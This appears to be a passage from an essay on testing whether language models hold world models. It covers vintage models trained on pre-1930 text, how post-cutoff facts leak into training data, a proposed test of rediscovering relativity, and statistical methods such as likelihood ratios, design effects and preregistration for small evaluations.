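When someone asked talkie who was US president in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of the laws he signed, though it gave the wrong year for the Emergency Banking Act. The answer must come from a leak, because nobody in 1930 could have guessed the titles of the laws, even if a well-informed person might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president. Levine and colleagues attribute this exchange to the final model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion-parameter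 version in another. They also found that the final model had some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Leaks like this are hard to prevent. Libraries record the wrong date for some documents, and old books come with modern introductions and footnotes. Scanned pages contain ownership stamps and catalogue numbers. Luo and colleagues mention a model of London English from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google".

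Software that transcribes old pages can introduce errors or modern information into the training text. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts, because it contains a modern language model.

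Later training can cause leaks too. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, the researchers had one version of Claude grade its replies and another chat with it. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to 1930, and the smaller version wrote in modern-style lists after the training.

### TypewriterLM and two measures of leakage

Luo and colleagues took more precautions with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, about 98% of it books from Harvard's library. When they taught the model to answer questions, they accepted an answer only if its words came from a historical source passage or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

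They then collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and used two measures of leakage. The first was surprise, calculated the same way as for talkie. Surprise began to rise for events shortly before each vintage model's cutoff and stayed higher for later events. For Llama 3.1, a modern model with 8 billion parameters, it was about the same for all periods, though slightly lower for recent ones.

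The second measure was recall. The researchers described an event without its year, then asked the model what the event was and when it happened. They kept 1,744 events that a small Gemini model could explain and date correctly, and used the same Gemini model to grade the answers. Under the strict rule, an answer needed the right year and some correct information beyond the description. The relaxed rule did not require the year.

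| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The low rates for later events mean little without the rates for earlier ones. TimeCapsuleLLM had no detected leaks, but it could hardly recall anything from its own period either. A better measure is a model's relaxed rate for later events divided by its relaxed rate for earlier ones. This ratio is about 3% for TypewriterLM and a little under 2% for talkie, so talkie may have leaked less in proportion to what it can recall, although its absolute rate is higher. These figures are based on only about seven answers for TypewriterLM and about nine for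 talkie, and some of those may have been lucky guesses.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to particular volumes. Both volumes belonged to series that began before 1913. The library's catalogue gave the year the series began rather than the year of the volume, so the filter did not remove them.

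A model could also pass a test about famous events and still have trained on a 1920 article about relativity. A misdated volume of a physics journal would compromise the relativity test far more than a page about Czechoslovakia would. Anyone who uses a vintage model to test for a particular discovery should therefore search the training text for that discovery.

### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to Hassabis's test in the project Machina Mirabilis. Hla's model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters and an intended training cutoff of 1900, before quantum theory and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. Hla hoped it would arrive at all three. 张 reports that Hla described physical effects to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, and gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment.

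In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by supposing that light arrives in packets, each with an energy proportional to its frequency. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which resembles the first half of Einstein's idea. But most of its answers failed. They imitated the language of old physics texts without connecting the effects to one another.

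The answer about pulses is also less original than it may seem. Isaac Newton had treated light as a stream of particles, and in 1897 George Stokes explained X-rays as irregular pulses, so a model trained on nineteenth-century physics could have taken the idea from either. What was new in 1905 was the link to frequency. If each packet has energy hf, where f is the frequency and h is a constant, and an electron needs energy W to escape from the metal, then the fastest electrons leave with energy

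K = hf − W.

In the photoelectric effect, brighter light of the same colour releases more electrons, but not faster ones. A tester could ask the model what happens when the light gets brighter and when it changes from green to violet. If the model mentions pulses of light but gets these questions wrong, its answer shouldn't count as a near-discovery.

The cutoff is also in some doubt. In describing one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla notes that the standard GPT-1900 "includes some post-1900 data". Another version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, appears to be built on that standard model. Hla trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot objects and radioactivity. This training gives the model a large hint, since nobody could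 tell physicists in 1900 which of their many unsolved puzzles would overturn the theory and which had ordinary explanations.

Including the elevator thought experiment in the prompt also gives the model a large hint. Suppose someone is in a closed elevator in deep space that is accelerating upwards. When they let go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at the same moment, as if both had fallen under gravity. This illustrates Einstein's equivalence principle. A ray of light that crosses the elevator lands slightly lower on the far wall, because the elevator accelerates while the light is crossing, so gravity should bend light as well. A model given the elevator still has to make this fairly short inference about light, but it doesn't have to come up with the thought experiment.

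### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models can't come up with ideas like Einstein's elevator thought experiment. The paper starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter. In the diagram, a scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them, and checks the consequences against experience.

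Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes an explanation. Zahavy accepts that AI is good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but argues that general relativity required abduction.

Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because there was almost no error to learn from. Experiments had shown that a body's weight and its resistance to acceleration are proportional to within about one part in a billion, and Newton's law agreed with nearly every measurement. The main exception was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained by proposing an unseen planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had little reason to replace Newton's law, and might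 well have added Vulcan instead.

Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it needs axioms to start from. Zahavy thinks Einstein got the crucial axiom by imagining the sensations of a person in free fall, who would feel no gravity. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of finding an axiom this way because they have only words, and proposes combining them with simulated worlds in which an AI can act, for example by cutting an elevator's cable and observing what happens.

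The first part of this argument has a gap, which Zahavy partly acknowledges. Einstein had no reason in the data to look for a new theory, but he did have a theoretical one. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at a distance, which conflicts with Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism and with special relativity. Zahavy accepts that a modern AI could plausibly find such contradictions by searching the scientific literature. If so, a language model could have a reason to revise a theory that fits the data very well.

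Einstein may well have thought in images and feelings, but that doesn't show that nobody could reach the same idea through words. The fact that all bodies fall alike was in every physics textbook, and people routinely explain his elevator thought experiment to students in a paragraph. Experiments would have to test whether a model could come up with such a paragraph by itself, since its lack of a body doesn't rule that out.

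Recent results count against the broader claim that AI can't produce new ideas, though not decisively. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, because AI systems such as Co-Scientist have generated hypotheses whose predictions laboratories later confirmed. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT calls this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, but adds that it still combined ideas from the existing literature. A confirmed hypothesis in biology or a new abstraction in a proof is evidence of abduction on a small scale, but neither is a new set of axioms for physics.

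A cutoff of 1911 wouldn't test Zahavy's claim very well. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, so a complete collection of text up to 1911 would already contain the jump that Zahavy considers most important. The model would still have to connect gravity with the curvature of space and time and find the right equations. Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915, so success after a 1911 cutoff would only partly answer him. With a cutoff of 1904, the model would have to make the whole jump itself.

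### Small models and little text

So far, the failures of vintage models provide little evidence on that question, because the models are so weak. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science with an easier and a harder part, and on HellaSwag, in which the model must pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. Guessing would get about 25% right on each.

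| Model | Parameters | ARC, easier | ARC, harder | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on modern text | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder school questions. A model that weak would not be expected to invent quantum mechanics, and its failure to do so doesn't show that language models in general can't. Even Qwen3-4B is tiny compared with the leading models of late 2026.

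Some of the gap comes from modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday HellaSwag questions in the prose of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%, while the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which was still far higher. Results on *Chronologic*, a test of how well models represent the past, also depend on the scoring. Talkie did best when models were scored on which answer they gave the highest probability, partly because modern models favoured modern-sounding answers. On another set of scores, talkie got 20 to 23 on knowledge questions, while the current models Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 94 and 98.

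Better vintage models may be possible, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less. Scientific text is even scarcer, and papers of the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training data. Both TypewriterLM and talkie were also trained mainly on English, but Einstein wrote in German, and much of the mathematics he needed for general relativity was in German, French and Italian.

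The models that might be able to discover relativity have already trained on thousands of explanations of it and can recognize it even from its algebra. That leaves only models trained on older text, which are probably too weak to pass the test. Until that changes, easier targets would be more informative. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions from soon after 1930, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter, Alan Turing's abstract computing machine and the photocopying process. A model with a cutoff of 1870 could try to predict the properties of germanium from those of its neighbours, where simple averaging already gives good answers. If a model can't do that, its failure with relativity isn't due to the special difficulty of forming new axioms.

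A tester could also lead both talkie and its modern twin through the elevator argument one step at a time. The twin is the same size as talkie, but its training text very probably included many explanations of the elevator. If even the twin can't get from the elevator to the bending of light, talkie's failure is probably due to its size or training method, and a larger model might succeed.

### If a vintage model did find relativity

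Suppose a model with a clean cutoff of 1911 produced general relativity. Neither memorization nor word association could explain this, because the theory's equations connect many quantities that nobody had connected before. The result would be very strong evidence that a model trained on text can work out how part of the world behaves beyond anything in that text, though the model would deserve less credit the more help it had.

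Several other people came close to Einstein's results. Henri Poincaré used special relativity's formula for time before Einstein did, but he called the quantity fictitious, while Einstein took it to be simply time. Marcel Grossmann, the mathematician who worked with Einstein on gravity, had nearly the right equations by 1913, but the two men rejected them because they mistakenly thought the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. In 1915 David Hilbert was racing Einstein to find the equations for gravity. So other excellent mathematicians could have taken the last steps once someone had set the problem.

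This makes a success by a vintage model less surprising, and Zahavy's jump look more like a series of smaller steps. Hilbert worked on the problem after Einstein had spent years explaining why gravity needed a new theory and what the theory should satisfy. A prompt that asks for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity gives a model some of the same help. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) argues that choosing the right question or principle is the main skill AI still lacks in physics. It divides discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and puts general relativity in the last group. It gives examples of AI discoveries for the first two groups but only a question mark for the third. A model that finds the theory after someone else has posed the problem has not shown that it would have posed the problem itself.

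The experimenter also knows which ideas will work. Physicists around 1900 had the ingredients of Einstein's elevator thought experiment, but they also had the hypothetical planet Vulcan and many repairs to the ether theory. A hint that includes only the elevator's ingredients is much more useful than anything they had. Similarly, if a model writes a thousand answers and someone who knows modern physics picks the best one, that person has supplied some of the knowledge.

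To limit this, an experimenter should write all the hints in advance, publish every answer, and have the answers marked by someone who doesn't know which hints the model received. The experimenter should also give the model equally strong hints towards theories that failed. If the model argues just as well for Vulcan when the hints point to Vulcan, it is following the hints rather than judging the physics.

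Numerical predictions would help the grader distinguish general relativity from theories that merely sound like it. Between 1911 and 1915, physicists proposed several theories of gravity that predicted different amounts of bending for starlight passing the edge of the Sun and different values for the then-unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit.

| Theory | Bending of starlight | Extra shift of Mercury's orbit per century |
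|---|---|---|
| Equivalence principle alone, Einstein, 1911 | 0.87 | No figure |
| Einstein and Grossmann's draft, 1913 | 0.87 | 18 forwards |
| Gunnar Nordström's theory, 1913 | 0 | 7 backwards |
| General relativity, 1915 | 1.75 | 43 forwards |
| Measured | about 1.75 | 43 forwards |

The elevator argument by itself gives only half of the bending, because it leaves out the curvature of space. A model that predicts 0.87 arcseconds has repeated Einstein's reasoning of 1911, while one that predicts 1.75 has probably found something very close to the full theory. Starlight is also a safer question than Mercury, because nobody measured the bending of starlight until 1919. The figure for Mercury would be in the training text, so a model could adjust a theory until it gave the right answer.

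## Scoring the test and weighing the result

If a vintage model correctly predicted the bending of starlight, that single answer would be strong evidence of a generalizing world model. Most tests give less striking results, such as 28 right answers out of 40, and the tester has to work out how much evidence they provide.

The usual tool for weighing a result is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under a rival. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Northcott used the ratio to compare economic hypotheses.

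### A worked example with 40 questions

In a hypothetical test, a tester makes up eight islands and gives each one's latitude and longitude and some details of life there. A language model then answers five four-option questions about each island.

One island lies at 35° south, but its description mentions pine forests, herring and wool sweaters, which are more common in texts about northern countries. The tester asks which month has the longest day. The correct answer is December, because the island is in the southern hemisphere. A word-association baseline, which copies the answer from real places with similar descriptions, gives June. The tester keeps only questions where the baseline's answer differs from the one worked out from the coordinates.

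A language model with a good world model would still make some mistakes, so suppose it would get 80% of these questions right. A language model that relies on association wouldn't always make the same mistakes as the baseline, so suppose it would get 40% right. Each right answer is then twice as probable under the first explanation (0.8/0.4), and each wrong answer is three times as probable under the second (0.6/0.2). For k right answers out of 40, the likelihood ratio is

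2^k / 3^(40 − k).

| Right answers | What the result favours |
|---|---|
| 22 | Association, by 92 to 1 |
| 24 | Association, by 2.6 to 1 |
| 25 | Structure, by 2.3 to 1 |
| 28 | Structure, by 505 to 1 |

The break-even point lies between 24 and 25 right answers. Each additional right answer replaces a wrong one, so it multiplies the ratio by six. Someone who gave the world model a 1% chance before the test should give it about an 84% chance after a score of 28.

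### When 40 answers count as eight

That calculation treats the 40 answers as independent, but a model that misreads an island's latitude may get all five of its questions wrong. In the extreme case, the five answers about an island are always all right or all wrong, so the tester has only eight observations. The ratio of 505 shrinks to its fifth root, about 3.5. (A score of exactly 28 couldn't occur in that case, but five islands right would give a ratio of 1.2 and six would give 7.1.) The person who started at 1% should now be at about 3% instead of 84%.

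Most real cases fall between these extremes. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent items they are worth. With five questions per island and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 40 questions are worth about 13 and the ratio is about 8.

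Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, so DROP was about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only about 10%. A tester therefore has to measure the dependence rather than assume a typical value. Asking each of the 40 questions four times reduces the randomness in each question's score, but the test still covers only 40 questions about eight islands.

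Small tests also need different error bars. The usual formula assumes a large sample, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it usually makes error bars much too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero. The paper recommends Bayesian methods or, for independent questions, the Wilson interval. For 28 right out of 40, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 55% to 82%, which includes the 80% expected of a world model and excludes the 40% expected of association. If the answers are so closely related that all 40 carry only as much information as eight independent ones, the interval runs from 37% to 90% and includes both.

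The tester could write more islands and ask fewer questions about each. This would allow fewer checks on whether linked answers are consistent, but would give better evidence about islands that aren't in the test. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim about a world model is about the wider population, so the error bars have to account for the choice of islands.

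Many benchmark papers leave out such calculations. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that statistical testing was rare. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The rival matters more than the surprise

Suppose a model answers 20 yes-or-no questions and gets them all right. A guesser would do that about once in a million attempts. If a model with a world model would always get them right, a perfect score is about a million times more likely from such a model than from a guesser. Even someone who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the model had a world model should become almost certain that it does.

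But guessing is seldom the most plausible rival. If a collection of shortcuts would get 90% of the questions right, it would get all 20 right with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The probability of a world model then rises only from 1% to about 8%:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.12) ≈ 0.08.

That person would need to see 44 right answers in a row to reach even odds. On questions where the rival gets only 40% right, five in a row would almost be enough.

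The island test is just as sensitive to the choice of rival. If a better association method would get 60% right instead of 40%, a score of 28 favours association by about 1.3 to 1, rather than structure by 505 to 1. The tester should therefore build the strongest baseline available and measure its score, since a weak one can make an ordinary result look like a pass on a severe test. The other rivals, such as verbatim recall and local rules of thumb, each need their own expected score.

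It also helps to run the test on systems whose abilities are already known. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a common check on simplified models of physical systems, which is whether a model's variables predict their own future. A "model" that represents every state as zero passed this check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, because zero always stays zero and so its predictions are perfect. It failed a second check every time, which measured whether the model kept information about observable quantities. In the island test, a program that calculates from the coordinates should pass easily, and the word-association baseline should fail. If either result is wrong, the tester should fix the test before using it on a language model.

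### Fixing the test before the run

Testers can fit their claims about a model to the data, just as theorists can. For example, a tester might read the answers and then decide that two questions the model got wrong were ambiguous. Dropping those questions would raise the ratio from 505 to more than 4,500.

Preregistration makes this much harder. Before the run, the tester writes down the questions, the correct answers, the score expected under each explanation, the scoring rule and the acceptable reasons for dropping a question, then puts the document in a time-stamped archive. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol of this kind for AI tests. Testers may still change the plan, but they must report and explain each change.

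Zhang locked the criteria for the altered-physics worlds by publishing a hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if even one character is edited. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, fixed numerical limits for its claims and then scored the final test data once. Nine of 13 outcomes came out as specified, and knowing about the four failures helps readers judge the nine successes.

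Any results the tester saw before registering also belong in the document. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) discloses that two pairs of models had already been tried when its plan was written, and it leaves all 99 results for those pairs out of its main averages.

Preregistration is weaker when the model is already available, because a tester can privately find a prompt that gives the desired score and then register it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the plan for a model that doesn't exist yet, with a rule for which new models qualify. They tried this on two tasks where the true answer was known. In one, models read food diaries and judged which of two days had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in 50% of the pairs, and a setup counted as a successful hack if the model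 chose the second day at least 53% of the time. In 32 of 44 cases, the hack failed on the next model.

The threshold was low enough for chance to explain many of these hacks. There were only 100 pairs of days, and about 24% of all valid results on this task reached the 53% threshold. A hack that had worked on one model worked on the next in 27% of cases, which is only slightly more often. This is good evidence that the method removes the benefit of privately choosing a prompt, but a quarter of the setups would still have given a false result, so a stricter threshold is also needed.

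The wait for the next model averaged about two weeks. But if the tester publishes the questions for a novel-prediction test, that model could be trained on them. The tester can instead publish only a hash of the questions and release the questions after the run.

### Counting every attempt

A model that relies on association would score 25 or more on the 40 questions by luck about once in 300 runs, if its answers are independent. With 27 independent runs, the chance that at least one reaches 25 is about 9%. If the answers are instead right or wrong together in groups of five, a single run reaches 25 about 17% of the time, and at least one of 27 runs almost certainly will.

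The number 27 comes from Meta, which privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and released the best, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows that choosing the best of several scores biases the published score upward. The bias is smaller when the variants are closely related, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Even without hidden variants, the top score on a public leaderboard is probably partly due to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this luck inflates the winning score by more than one percentage point on seven of 14 benchmarks.

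Allowing repeated tries at a single question can distort the result more. If a model gets four independent tries at each island question and one success is enough, a 40% chance of being right on each try becomes an 87% chance of passing the question. That is higher than the 80% expected of a world model with one try. The tester should report the average over all tries, or calculate new expected scores for the four-try rule.

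### Partial credit and probabilities

A count of right answers doesn't record which wrong answers a model gave. Suppose a model with a world model gives the baseline's answer 5% of the time and some other wrong answer 15% of the time, while a model relying on association gives them 45% and 15% of the time, respectively. The totals are the same as before, but an error that matches the baseline now favours association by nine to one, and any other error favours neither explanation.

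With 28 right answers, three errors that match the baseline and nine others, the result favours structure by about 370,000 to 1. If all 12 errors match the baseline, the same score favours association by about 1,050 to 1. (Both figures again assume independent answers.)

Numerical answers can earn partial credit for being close, but closeness alone can mislead. In the earlier question about altered gravity, where the right answer was 35%, a recited 25% is closer than a miscalculated 50%. The tester should therefore record which rival explanation, if any, a wrong answer matches. Scoring the direction of a change separately from its size also helps, because the errors in Decay World were in the size.

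A model can also state a probability for each option. It then gets more credit for giving the right month 90% than 30%, whereas a count of correct top choices could treat the two alike. The Brier score and the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer both reward honest probabilities, but the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Both scores depend on whether the model can judge how much it knows. A language model with an accurate world model but too little confidence could score badly, so the tester should report the count of correct top choices as well.

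If a model answers without writing out its reasoning first, the tester can read the probability of each answer directly from the network. Miller recommends this because it removes the randomness of sampling a single answer. It doesn't work for a model that reasons first, because each chain of thought may lead to different probabilities.

### Prompts, reasoning time and tools

A model's score also depends on its instructions, the time it has for reasoning and the tools it can use. With a tool for running code, a model can put an island's coordinates into the standard formula for distances on a sphere. A right answer shows that it chose the right formula and entered the right numbers. If it has to answer at once, the same question tests what the network can do without working anything out in writing. Both are reasonable tests, but the 80% and 40% might be quite different in each, so the tester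 needs to estimate them separately.

Running the same questions with and without the tool shows how much the tool contributes. Miller advises comparing such scores question by question instead of comparing averages, because hard questions tend to be hard in both conditions.

The test with false capitals showed that wording alone can change a model's answers, so a tester may need to try several prompts on questions that are not in the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments that includes the United States, Britain and Japan. Its *Best Practice* (2026) suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust the setup and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. A final test of 40 questions would then require between 133 and 200 questions in total, though the document adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the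 percentages. For the island test, the two sets should contain different islands, not different questions about the same ones.

The same guidance calls for recording the settings that the tester tried and discarded, and reporting how much reasoning effort the model used. The tester should spend as much effort improving the baseline as the prompt. Otherwise the comparison partly measures how hard the tester worked on each.

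### Testing the explanation separately

A model can predict correctly without stating the rules correctly. In Zhang's world where force produces speed, the models made the right predictions in 14 of 15 runs, but in five of those 14 they had not stated the rules properly. In three of the four runs where Gemini 3.1 Pro fell back on the real law when stating its rules, it still predicted the invented world correctly. Either its predictions didn't come from the rules it wrote, or it could use a rule that it failed to write down correctly.

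Conversely, a model may write that southern islands have their longest day in December, as textbooks do, and then answer June. In SciLaws-Bench, some formulas also fitted the data well but had the wrong structure.

The tester can check whether the model uses its written explanation by changing details in the question. If the model writes that only latitude determines the longest day, replacing the wool sweaters with coconut palms should leave its answer the same, and moving the island to 35° north should change it to June. To check whether the explanation is any good, the tester can give it to a person or another program and see whether the right answers follow from it. Asking the model to check its own work is not enough, because when Zhang's models reviewed runs that contained an error, they reported no error at least two-thirds of the time.

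### Reading the three kinds of test together

The tests on unfamiliar entities, altered laws and later discoveries each rule out different rival explanations, so the three results together are more informative than their average. Multiplying the three likelihood ratios is valid only if the tests don't share a weakness. For example, a confusing prompt format could lower all three scores.

In the table, a pass means the result clearly favours a world model over the strongest baseline, after checks for leaked answers. Any other result is a fail. The table gives the most likely explanations, and more than one may be true.

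| Unfamiliar entities | Altered laws | Later discoveries | Explanations left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | A world model of the domain, or a set of local rules broad enough to cover everything tested |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Good reasoning from what the prompt supplies, with too little knowledge of the actual world; or discoveries that nobody could have predicted |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | A world model that the language model can't adjust, averaging over similar real cases, or a refusal to accept the altered law |
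| Fail | Pass | Pass | A world model that the language model can't apply to new names, or a poor introduction of the new entities |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Averaging over similar entities, or word associations that the baseline missed |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Calculation from the stated rule, with little knowledge of the domain |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | An undetected leak, a continuing trend, or knowledge of which results are common |
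| Fail | Fail | Fail | Memorization or shortcuts that work only on familiar cases, or a test format that keeps the model from using what it has learned |
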